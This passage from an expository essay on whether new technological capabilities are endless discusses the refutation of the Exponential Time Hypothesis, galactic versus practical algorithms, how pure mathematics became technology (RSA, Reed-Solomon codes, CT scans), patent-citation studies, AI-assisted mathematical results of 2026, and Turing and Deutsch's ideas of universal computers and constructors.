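The third conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause is a condition on up to three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms take about 1.33ⁿ, which is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero.

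OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in late October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies' algorithms count all the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. Their running time has the form

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent is now n times a factor that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. But the factor shrinks very slowly. If we ignore log log n, halving the factor requires doubling √log n, and therefore quadrupling log n. A formula with a million variables would have to grow to 10²⁴ variables.

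*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) traces this slowness to how the algorithm works. The algorithm divides the clauses into groups and gives each group a table of the ways its variables could be set. Groups that share a variable must agree on its value. The algorithm rewrites the tests of this agreement as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes less computation to evaluate, then merges groups and repeats the procedure on the result. Each extra level of repetition cuts the exponent by about 29% but at least squares the number of groups required.

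Both companies say that nobody should expect to run these algorithms. Majdoddin reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, its bound beats trying every combination only when the formula has more than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ clauses, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, gives a figure of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. That is close to Majdoddin's estimate of the size at which the original algorithm would beat the best earlier algorithms, rather than brute force, on formulas with as many clauses as variables. For 3-SAT formulas in general, the estimate is 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion.

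OpenAI's algorithm has an even simpler limitation. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, it tries every combination of values, just as the most obvious algorithm does. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from the algorithm's settings that the main version does this whenever there are fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and a second version does so below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

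The refutation had much larger effects on theory. It also disproves the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, because that hypothesis implies the refuted one. The argument that computers need about n² steps to find the fewest edits between two strings therefore no longer works, although nobody gets a faster method. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds many such arguments on a still weaker hypothesis, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. A discovery that changed what people can do would probably have to disprove this hypothesis too, and by a wide margin. With 1,000 variables, the number of steps would still be about 2⁵⁰¹ if ε were 0.1, but about 3 billion, a few seconds' work, if ε were 0.5.

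People were solving large formulas even when almost everyone believed the original hypothesis. Engineers used programs called SAT solvers to check circuit designs, and still do. These programs can handle many industrial formulas with a million variables or more, because those formulas have structure that the worst cases lack.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to a large matrix divided into four blocks, and then to smaller blocks within those, reduces the number of steps to about n^2.81. Mathematicians use ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. Coppersmith and Winograd had lowered the known upper limit on ω to about 2.3755 by 1990, and Dupont and colleagues lowered it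 to 2.371177 in August 2026. For matrices with a million rows, the improvement since 1990 reduces the number of steps by about 6%, ignoring constant factors.

The matrix multiplication methods with the record exponent of 2.371 are useless in practice because of their constant factors. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.371 is about 3 billion, but these figures leave out the constants. The record-holding methods depend on elaborate constructions that make them faster than the ordinary method only for matrices far too large to store, so numerical software uses the ordinary method or occasionally Strassen's. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan call such algorithms "galactic" because they would be the best choice only on inputs too big for anyone on Earth to have.

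### Improvements that changed practice

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates the strength of n frequencies in it. Each frequency's strength is a sum of all n samples, each multiplied by its own factor, so the direct method takes n² multiplications. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster method, the fast Fourier transform. It transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately and then combines the results with n/2 further multiplications. It transforms each half by splitting it again in the same way, and so on.

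With eight samples, the direct method takes 64 multiplications. The fast one has three levels of combining, with four multiplications at each, for a total of 12. In general it takes (n/2) log₂ n:

| Samples | Direct method | Fast Fourier transform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 12 | 5 |
| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 11,264 | 372 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 10.5 million | 105,000 |

A 4G phone on a wide channel transforms 2,048 samples about 14,000 times a second to separate the frequencies that carry its data. Computing the transform directly would take about 59 billion multiplications a second. The fast Fourier transform takes about 160 million, few enough for a cheap battery-powered chip. It also speeds up problems that seem unrelated to signal processing. Fischer mentions that it finds three equally spaced numbers in a set of whole numbers up to N in about N log N steps instead of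 N².

Linear programming means choosing quantities to minimize a cost or maximize a profit within constraints such as limited supplies. In integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns crews to flights. In 2022 Thorsten Koch and three colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with those from 2020. They found that better algorithms had made linear programming about nine times faster and integer programming about 50 times faster. Computers had also become about 20 times faster, so the total speedup was about 180-fold for linear programming and 1,000-fold for integer programming.

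A thousandfold speedup cuts a day's calculation to about a minute and a half. An airline that could once only plan its crews in advance could then reassign them while a storm was disrupting its flights. The average speedups also leave out some of the progress, because Koch and his colleagues found many problems that old solvers could not solve in any reasonable time but modern ones solve in seconds.

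The gains came from many separate improvements, such as simplifying a problem before solving it and ruling out large groups of bad solutions early. They did not require a lower exponent. Integer programming is NP-hard, and every known method still takes exponential time in the worst case. A survey like Sherry and Thompson's, which counts only worst-case asymptotic improvements, would leave these gains out.

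### What separates the two groups

Suppose an old algorithm takes nᵃ steps and a new one takes C × nᵃ⁻ᵈ, where d is the reduction in the exponent and C is the price paid in extra work. The new one is faster only when

n > C^(1/d).

If C is 10 and d is 1, the new algorithm is better for any input larger than 10. The fast Fourier transform is close to this case, because it replaces a factor of n with a logarithm. If C is 10 and d is 0.0008, as for 3SUM, the new algorithm is better only for inputs larger than 10¹²⁵⁰. A small d therefore makes the gain tiny at any realistic size and even a slight increase in the constant impossible to make up.

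The solvers improved by lowering the constant factor in their running time, or by exploiting patterns in real problems, so they helped at problem sizes already in use. Airlines and telephone companies already knew what they would do with a faster calculation, and in some cases speed was all they lacked. By contrast, a thousandfold speedup of a calculation that already finishes in a millisecond would rarely let anyone do anything new.

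By these standards, the discoveries of autumn 2026 have not yet given anyone a new practical capability of this kind. They show that a result can overturn what experts believed about a whole field and still leave every feasible calculation as slow as before. A larger reduction in the same exponents, however, would matter a great deal.

### Whether impractical algorithms become practical

Linear programming is an encouraging precedent. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a computer can solve linear programs in polynomial time, but his method was much slower in practice than the older simplex method. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a different polynomial method, and its descendants are now standard in commercial solvers. A similar advance in primality testing had less effect on practice. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the first proven polynomial-time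 test that uses no random choices. Others made it much faster, but most software still uses older randomized tests, because programmers can make the chance of a wrong answer negligible.

Researchers began improving the 3SUM algorithm within days. The original explanation of its main step took about 18 pages, and Karingula and Lovett soon cut this to seven. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then gave a version that takes about five pages in all. It writes numbers in binary and treats each as the set of positions where it has a 1. If two numbers have no 1 in the same position, adding them combines the two sets, as when 101 and 010 make 111. Most pairs do overlap, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random, enough times that the right pair probably has no overlap in at least one attempt.

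This version also works for finding any fixed odd number of terms, from five up, that add up to zero, which the original approach did not seem able to do. These are gains in understanding and scope. Chan and colleagues thought better explanations were perhaps more important than small further reductions in the exponent.

A faster algorithm for one problem can also lead to faster algorithms for others. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for cluster editing, the problem of changing as few links as possible in a network so that it splits into separate, fully connected groups. If someone found a 3-SAT algorithm that was fast at ordinary sizes, this method might make it useful for sorting data into clusters. For now, the resulting speed-up appears only when the inputs are impossibly large.

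In a few days of work with Claude, Majdoddin lowered those sizes. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the size at which Anthropic's algorithm could start to beat the best earlier ones fell from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. That is still about 10¹²⁶ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT formulas in general, the estimate fell only to 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

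Majdoddin also proved a limit to this kind of tuning. No algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's and all of Majdoddin's improvements to it can gain anything on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants. This calculation counts only the largest term in the running time, so the true threshold could be higher. OpenAI's algorithm is outside the class, but Majdoddin estimates that even with plausible improvements it would need formulas with about 2³⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ clauses to gain anything. A practical algorithm based on Anthropic's would have to rewrite the tests of agreement in a way that no known construction does, and Majdoddin argues that even this would not be enough on its own.

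## How often pure mathematics has become technology

Engineers wanted faster Fourier transforms and better linear programming before anyone supplied them. Applications are more surprising if the mathematics had no practical purpose when people discovered it. The usual example is number theory, the study of whole numbers. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, the number theorist G. H. Hardy (1940) took comfort in the belief that nobody had found a "warlike purpose" for number theory or relativity. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years.

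He was already a little out of date about relativity. In the winter of 1938–39, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had used Einstein's relation between mass and energy to estimate how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Number theory took longer to find a use. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used it to design a public-key cipher. GCHQ kept this secret, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found the same method, now called RSA after their initials, in 1977.

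You can make a toy RSA key from the primes 3 and 11. Their product is 33, and (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. You then choose two numbers whose product is one more than a multiple of 20, such as 3 and 7. You publish 33 and 3 and keep 7 secret. To send you the number 4, I calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. You calculate 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divide by 33 and get the remainder 4. An eavesdropper who could factor 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the 7.

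The method works because of a theorem about remainders that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, 210 years before Cocks used it. A new idea about communication made the theorem useful: the key that locks a message can be public if nobody can work out the unlocking key from it. James Ellis had this idea at GCHQ around 1970, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in 1976. The method also needed computers to handle the large numbers. The United States government classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996, so number theory did acquire a warlike purpose, though Hardy's forecast of "many years" was fair.

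### Orbits, codes and scanners

Three other cases have waits of very different lengths:

| Mathematics | Application | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Conic sections (Apollonius, about 200 BC) | Orbit of Mars (Johannes Kepler, 1609) | About 1,800 years |
| Finite fields (Évariste Galois, 1830) | Error-correcting codes (Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon, 1960) | 130 years |
| Radon transform (Johann Radon, 1917) | First CT scan of a patient (1971) | 54 years |

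Conic sections are the curves you get by slicing a cone, such as ellipses and parabolas. Kepler turned to ellipses because his best model based on circles missed some of Tycho Brahe's unusually accurate measurements of Mars by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width in the sky, and he trusted the measurements. Spacecraft engineers now use the same geometry. A simple route to Mars is half of an ellipse that touches the orbits of Earth and Mars. The ellipse's average distance from the Sun is about 1.26 times that of Earth's orbit, so by Kepler's third law a full circuit would take 1.26^1.5 years, or about 1.41 years. The trip takes half as long, roughly eight and a half months.

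The 1,800-year wait is somewhat misleading, because conic sections had an earlier use. Diocles, who lived at about the same time as Apollonius, proved that a parabolic mirror focuses sunlight at a point.

A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). One example is the set of remainders after division by 7, which are 0 to 6. Suppose you want to send the numbers 2 and 3 over a noisy line. You can use them to define the line y = 2 + 3x and send its values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, keeping only remainders after division by 7. These are 2, 5, 1 and 4. If noise turns the 1 into a 6, three of the four values still fit y = 2 + 3x. No other line fits three, because two different lines agree at one point at most, so the receiver can recover the message.

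Engineers want symbols of one byte, which has 256 possible values. Ordinary remainders after division by 256 don't work, because 2 × 128 leaves remainder 0, the same as 2 × 0, so division by 2 is unreliable. Galois had shown how to build a different arithmetic with 256 elements in which division always works, except by 0. Applying it also required the theory of communication over noisy channels, which Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming started in the late 1940s. Compact discs brought Reed and Solomon's codes into homes in 1982.

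The CT scanner has a different history. An X-ray beam dims as it crosses the body, and the dimming shows the total density along its path. Radon had proved that the totals along all straight lines through a flat slice determine the density at every point in the slice. Four squares are enough to show the idea:

| | |
|---|---|
| a | b |
| c | d |

Suppose the rows add up to 3 and 8, the left column to 4 and the diagonal a + d to 6. Adding the top row, the left column and the diagonal gives 3a + b + c + d = 13. The whole grid adds up to 11, so 2a = 2 and a is 1. So b is 2, c is 3 and d is 5.

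But Radon's paper doesn't seem to have led to the scanner. The physicist Allan Cormack solved the problem again in 1963 and learned of Radon's solution only in the early 1970s. Godfrey Hounsfield, the engineer who built the first scanner at the British company EMI, didn't use Radon's formula either. His machine took 28,800 readings for each slice, from which a computer calculated the densities of 6,400 small squares.

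Cormack's experience shows that people sometimes work out the mathematics they need when they need it, whether or not someone has already published it. This complicates the common argument that applications depend on earlier pure research. Peter Rowlett, who collected seven cases of unexpected applications for *Nature* in 2011, stresses that nobody can force them and that they can take centuries. His blog post about the project, The Aperiodical's *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011), gives the example of topology, which mathematicians studied for 250 years before anyone used it in robotics and the study of DNA. He argues that those uses depended on all that earlier work, which is plausible for topology because nobody could quickly recreate 250 years of it.

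### What citations can measure

Citations allow something closer to a count than historians' chosen cases do. Patents list earlier work that bears on whether an invention is new, sometimes including scientific papers. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers in science and engineering in one network. If a patent cites a paper, the paper is one step from technology. If no patent cites it but a one-step paper does, it is two steps away, and so on.

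Kellogg Insight's *connection between science and patents*, an article from Jones's business school, reports that 80% of the papers with at least one citation connect to a patent through such a chain. But patents cite only about 10% of all the papers directly, according to the review of earlier work in the European Research Council's *Assessing the Influence ERC funded Research Patented Inventions* (2023). The fields closest to patents include nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science, while mathematics is the farthest away. Patents cite mathematics papers directly less often than those of any other field, so most of the field's connections to patents run through other sciences.

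The 80% figure measures connection through citations, which can exist without use. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, by Arts and Melluso, summarizes surveys in which inventors said that roughly 50–70% of cited papers were not important to the patented technology. Academics likewise judged that more than half of the papers they cited had influenced them only slightly. If each citation independently had a one-half chance of reflecting real influence, only one in 16 chains of four citations would reflect influence at every step. But a paper can have many chains leading to patents, so its overall chance of having influenced one may be higher.

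The result also depends on whether researchers count projects or papers. The European Research Council looked for patent citations to 172,683 papers from 6,671 projects it had funded. Patents cited only 7.45% of the papers, but more than 40% of the projects had at least one cited paper. The share of papers cited was about 12% in the life sciences and 6.6% in physical sciences and engineering, the group that includes mathematics.

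Citations can also miss influence, especially that of old mathematics. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) points out that mathematicians commonly cite only the lesser-known theorems they use. An inventor who uses RSA has no reason to cite Euler. Arts and Melluso therefore looked for shared vocabulary. They extracted 27 million phrases, such as "monoclonal antibody", from 75 million papers in all fields and searched for them in 7.7 million US patents. About 71% of the phrases never appeared in a patent, and another 12% or so appeared in a patent before a paper. The remaining 17% or so went from science to technology.

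Half of the reused phrases had first appeared in a paper at least 46 years before the patent, while the median age of the papers that patents cited was only nine years. Citation studies therefore probably understate how much inventors rely on established science. However, a patent can reuse a phrase without using a theorem, and it can mention an idea without depending on it.

Economic studies produce much larger figures. *The economic impact of mathematical research in Italy* (2026), by Italy's national research council (CNR) and mathematical union (UMI), attributes €680 billion of value added to mathematical research, about 34% of the national total. A small number of old results in constant use could account for most of this figure, since it shows how much of the economy draws on mathematics rather than how many theorems are used.

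### The theorems that nobody counts

People remember the theorems that became useful and rarely list the ones that did not. Rowlett's project had this bias by design, because one of its aims was to give researchers more examples of unexpected applications, and it could find such examples even if they were rare.

The same problem can affect large datasets. *Linking Science and Industry* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2025) analyzed 117,590 papers from six fields, including mathematics, but included only papers that at least one patent had cited. Its data can therefore show which of these papers patents cited most, but not what share of all mathematics papers patents cite.

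In the 1970s, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam estimated that his colleagues were publishing about 200,000 theorems a year. At that rate, a historian who found a thousand useful theorems from one decade would have accounted for one in every 2,000 published. The rest would include theorems whose uses the historian had missed, theorems that would be used only later, and theorems that would never be used.

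Mathematicians seldom write about their unused theorems. One exception is a column for the Mathematical Association of America by a mathematician who had worked on infinity. The content of that work was never applied, but the way of thinking led to research later funded by the US Navy, the US Army and the National Security Agency. A count of applied theorems would leave out this benefit of training in pure mathematics. The benefit doesn't require an endless supply of useful theorems, since people can learn to think well by studying theorems that have no application.

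### New powers or better versions of old ones

The inexhaustibility argument depends less on the share of theorems that prove useful than on whether useful theorems keep bringing new kinds of capability. The four historical cases are mixed. Public-key encryption and the CT scanner both look like new kinds of capability. The first let two people who had never met exchange secrets over a line anyone could tap, and the second let doctors see a tumor inside the skull without surgery.

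Kepler's ellipses mainly improved astronomers' existing ability to predict where planets would be. They later helped engineers plan space missions, but rockets made those missions possible. Error-correcting codes also improved an existing capability. You can protect the numbers 2 and 3 against a single error by sending each of them three times, but that takes six numbers, while a more efficient code takes four. Someone else might classify these cases differently, and none of the citation studies separates improvements from new capabilities.

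The three modern applications arrived between 1960 and 1977, and all of them relied on electronic computers. Mathematicians had built up centuries of results that were too laborious to use by hand, and computers made many of them practical within a few decades. This may have been a one-time gain, in which case the rate of new applications in that period is a poor guide to the long run. Another machine, such as a large quantum computer, might make more old theorems useful, but then the number of such gains would depend on how many such machines there are to invent.

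Even a complete history could not settle whether applications are endless. Suppose mathematics had brought ten new kinds of capability in each of the last five centuries. That record would be equally consistent with an endless supply of new kinds and with a total of sixty. A long decline in the rate would be some evidence that they were running out, and a steady rate would suggest that the end was not close. The patent evidence can't show either trend, because it consists of counts of papers and phrases rather than kinds of capability.

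### Three famous results from 2026

One way to avoid counting only successes is to start with a list of discoveries and follow all of them. In 2026, AI models helped settle three well-known problems in pure mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis, Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the primes can stray from their expected frequency. One equivalent form uses a function called li(x), which estimates the number of primes up to x. For every x above 2,657, the error in this estimate is less than

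√x × ln x / 8π.

There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate is off by about 130, and the formula allows an error of up to 550.

Kanjilal (2026), in the newspaper column *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, suggested that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might change cryptography. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expected no "magical new technology" from it. The proof immediately confirmed hundreds of results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis. An anonymous fact check, plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, likewise concludes that bank and web encryption are unchanged. Knowing how many primes there are in a range doesn't reveal which two were multiplied to make a key.

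The proof did guarantee that at least one algorithm is correct. Gary Miller's 1976 test for primes is always correct if a generalized form of the hypothesis holds, and Alpöge's proof covers the form the test needs. For a 300-digit number, the guaranteed version takes up to about 950,000 rounds. The randomized tests in common use need only forty rounds to bring the chance of accepting a composite number below one in 10²⁴.

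The method that produced the proof may matter more than the theorem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. If he is right, that would be an important new capability, but it wouldn't depend on the theorem's result about primes.

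The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs among n points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, as The Decoder reported, so some arrangements have more pairs one unit apart than he thought possible.

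It is hard to see how an engineer could use this, because nobody can place real points exactly one unit apart. If you allow even a tiny error in the distance, the problem becomes easy, because you can put half of the points in one tight cluster and half in another, one unit away. With 100 points, this gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs almost exactly one unit apart. The techniques in the proof are more likely to be useful than the arrangements themselves.

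The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero has a polynomial inverse, meaning another polynomial map that reverses it. The determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²).

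A proof would have given mathematicians a simple test for whether such a map is reversible. Instead, by July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions, which also makes the conjecture false in every higher dimension. Terence Tao wrote that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Knowing that the determinant alone isn't a reliable test could prevent a mistake, but it doesn't provide a new way to reverse a map.

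None of the three results has led to a known technology so far, and neither have the faster algorithms of that autumn. But three is a very small sample. If one in ten major theorems eventually became useful, three chosen at random would include no useful ones about 73% of the time. These three were also not chosen at random, because mathematicians had made them famous for their difficulty and depth rather than their likely uses.

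A few months is also far too short a wait. Yates compares the Riemann hypothesis to the structure of the atom, which physicists studied before anyone had nuclear power. Even the shortest of the four historical waits was 54 years. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports a much shorter average, 3.7 years from a paper to its citation in a patent application. But its data come from European Research Council projects, the earliest of which began in 2007, so they could not include a wait of several decades.

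A theorem can become useful long after it is proved, so it is unfair to call a new one useless, but this also makes the claim of endless applications very hard to test. A fairer test would follow a list of problems that someone drew up long ago without knowing which would become useful. The 23 problems that David Hilbert published after his 1900 lecture in Paris would be a reasonable place to start, since they are more than a century old and include problems that have not led to technology as well as those that have.

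## Universal computers and universal constructors

Electronic computers made centuries of old mathematics useful within a few decades. Such gains might never end if people could keep inventing machines that each did something no earlier machine could. But a single general-purpose computer can imitate all the others, so in this respect computers reached their limit almost as soon as they appeared.

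Turing showed how in 1936. Suppose a small machine, F, swaps the 0s and 1s on its tape. It has one working state, A. If it reads 0 it writes 1, and if it reads 1 it writes 0. In both cases it moves right and stays in state A, and on a blank cell it stops. We can write the first two rules as the text A01RA and A10RA. A universal Turing machine starts with F's rules on its own tape, along with a copy of F's tape and a note of F's state and position. To imitate one step of F, it does the following:

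1. It looks up F's state and the symbol F is reading, say A and 0.
2. It searches the text for the rule that begins with A0, which is A01RA.
3. It changes the 0 to 1, moves the marker for F's position one cell to the right and records that F is still in state A.

It repeats this until F stops. The universal machine's own rules never change, so we can make it imitate a different machine just by giving it a different text.

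Imitation takes extra time, because the machine has to consult the text at every step. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that a well-designed universal machine can imitate T steps in about T log T steps. Imitating a million steps would therefore take about 20 million steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine being imitated.

A universal computer also needs enough memory. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, point out that a computer with a fixed amount of memory is strictly weaker than a Turing machine, however long it runs. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, therefore counts among a computer's abilities everything it could do if its users kept adding memory.

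Once a civilization has one general-purpose computer and can extend its memory, later computers can be faster, have more memory and run better programs, but they can't compute any new functions. Speed alone can still make new things possible. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, did about 385 multiplications a second. It could have computed the same Fourier transforms as a 4G phone, but those the phone does every second would have taken it nearly five days, which is too slow to carry a phone call.

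### Quantum computers as a test

Quantum computers are a good test of this claim because they work on different physical principles. The state of a quantum computer with n qubits consists of 2ⁿ amplitudes. An ordinary computer can store these numbers and update them after each operation. For 30 qubits there are about a billion, which fit in a laptop's memory. For 300 qubits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer could instead work out one amplitude at a time, which takes little memory but an enormous amount of time.

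*Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) notes that a Turing machine can simulate any standard quantum computer with finitely many qubits, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Because the Turing machine can predict the quantum computer's results to any desired accuracy, quantum computers add no new computable functions.

Quantum computers could still add capabilities. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers in polynomial time. People have known since antiquity how to factor numbers by trying one divisor after another, but a large quantum computer could do it fast enough to read messages that are now secure.

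### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A computer can simulate a bridge, but nobody can drive across the simulation. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be universal in what it builds. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes his picture of an automaton that floats among simple parts, picks them up and puts them together. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, lists its components:

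- The constructor reads an instruction tape and builds whatever the tape describes.
- The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- The controller runs the constructor and then the copier, attaches the new tape to the product and releases both.

If the tape describes a chair, the machine builds a chair and attaches a copy of the chair's instructions. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, it builds a second machine with its own tape, and that machine can do the same.

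Von Neumann's tape describes the machinery but not the tape itself. The machine follows the tape as instructions, and the copier duplicates it, much as cells both read and copy DNA. This avoids an endless regress, because a tape that also described itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on. Marletto (2014) argues in *Constructor Theory of Life* that accurate self-reproduction requires this arrangement unless the laws of physics already contain the organism's design.

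Von Neumann worked out the details of his constructor only for an imaginary world, a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states. According to *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes*, the constructor occupies several thousand cells. He had also tried to design one from atoms, but Marletto notes that he failed and that the grid model has lost its connection with actual physics.

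"Universal" also means less for constructors than for computers. Sayama stresses that a universal constructor can build everything in a given set of products, and the set depends on the parts it uses. A machine that can assemble anything from toy bricks can't bake bread. Bacteria copy themselves but can't build a radio, so self-reproduction doesn't imply universality either. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) describes a toy world in which a builder can make the parts for itself and for a Turing machine, but no automaton can construct everything.

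### Deutsch's universal constructor

In constructor theory, Deutsch tries to define universality without choosing a set of parts. He starts with tasks, which are physical transformations such as turning iron ore into steel. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst does in a chemical reaction. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably a constructor could perform it. A universal constructor is a programmable machine that could perform every task that any programmable machine could.

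He argues that such a machine is plausible. Engineers could translate the instructions for anything people know how to build into a program for robots with humanlike hands. Those robots could also build other robots, so they could do everything humans can achieve. If some possible task were beyond humans, some other beings could create the knowledge it requires and write it into a program for a robot of their own. The two robots, with a device that sends each job to the right one, would form a single machine that could do both sets of tasks.

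This step works for any finite number of kinds of robot. But if there were an endless series of kinds, each able to do something none of the earlier ones could, no finite machine assembled this way could do everything they could. The argument therefore makes a universal constructor plausible only if the series ends. Deutsch offers it as a plausibility argument and conjectures that a proof exists.

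Deutsch also ranks tasks by how many levels of construction they need. To make a steel screw, a universal constructor with only robot arms might first build a lathe, which is one level. To make a microchip, it might build a workshop that builds a lithography machine, which is two. He conjectures that some fixed number of levels is enough for every universal constructor to perform every possible task. If so, no possible product requires an endless chain of tools.

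A universal constructor would also avoid most of the overhead of simulating other machines, because it could build a specialized machine once and use it directly for every later job. For example, it could build a quantum computer instead of slowly simulating one.

Nobody has yet proved that a universal constructor is possible. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) assume that it is, saying only that they "expect that a proof exists" and citing a paper by Deutsch that is still in preparation. The experiments they review concern other parts of constructor theory, such as irreversibility in a quantum system. For universal constructors, they only suggest using programmable cells or tiny robots to look for a threshold between machines that perform a narrow range of tasks and machines whose range can be extended indefinitely.

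In 2012 Deutsch left open whether the smallest universal constructor might be the size of a molecule. The 2026 paper describes a universal constructor as necessarily macroscopic, because it has to maintain itself and find its own power and raw materials, while its user supplies only a program.

### A fixed repertoire and growing knowledge

Deutsch believes that progress has no limit, although a machine that can do everything possible might seem like the end of technology. According to Barnum's 2012 review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues in the book that every regularity in nature has an explanation, so people can solve any problem if they acquire the right knowledge, and that solving problems always leads to new ones.

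The two views are compatible because the laws of physics fix what a universal constructor could do, but not which programs anyone has written for it. Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations someone could bring about without creating new knowledge. Once universal constructors exist, he says, wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge. Owners of a constructor can use more of its fixed repertoire as they acquire new programs for it.

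Deutsch also argues that only a lack of knowledge, or of the resources that knowledge provides, can prevent a possible task from being done. If an obstacle remained no matter what anyone learned, that fact would be a law of nature, and the task would be impossible. Bostrom worries that a capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop. Deutsch's argument implies that the necessary knowledge could exist, but it doesn't show that anyone would find it, however long they searched.

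A civilization that has a universal constructor can still gain new capabilities by finding new programs for it. Suppose the civilization doesn't know how to cure a certain cancer. If a cure is possible, some program would make the constructor produce it. But people can't reliably cure the cancer until they find that program, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates that are only a thousand bits long. If we counted "making anything, given the program" as the only basic capability, Bostrom's conjecture would be true of this civilization even while its people were dying of curable diseases.

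Not every new program adds a capability, though. A new pattern for a programmable loom doesn't, because the weaver can get the program from a drawing. A reasonable test is whether people already have a method for turning a description of the result into a working program. If they need a discovery first, the discovery adds a capability. By this test, a general method for designing drugs would make many future drugs routine uses of an existing capability rather than new capabilities.

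No method can handle every description, because one that did could be used to solve the halting problem. There will always be descriptions that need a further discovery, but they may not describe anything people want. Programs, like designs, are endless, but this doesn't mean that they provide endless new kinds of capability.

Physics may also limit how many different results are possible. Borsten and Kim discuss the Bekenstein bound, which limits the number of distinguishable states of a system with a given size and energy. For a kilogram of matter in a ball two meters across, it allows at most about 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴³ states. Finitely many starting states and results allow only finitely many tasks. A civilization confined to a fixed region with a fixed amount of energy therefore can't gain new capabilities forever, although it would run out of time long before exhausting the possible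 tasks. Strictly endless progress would need endlessly growing resources as well as knowledge.

### Computing beyond Turing machines

What computers can do depends on physics. Deutsch argues that different laws of nature would make different functions computable, so we can't prove from mathematics alone that a Turing machine is the most powerful kind of computer.

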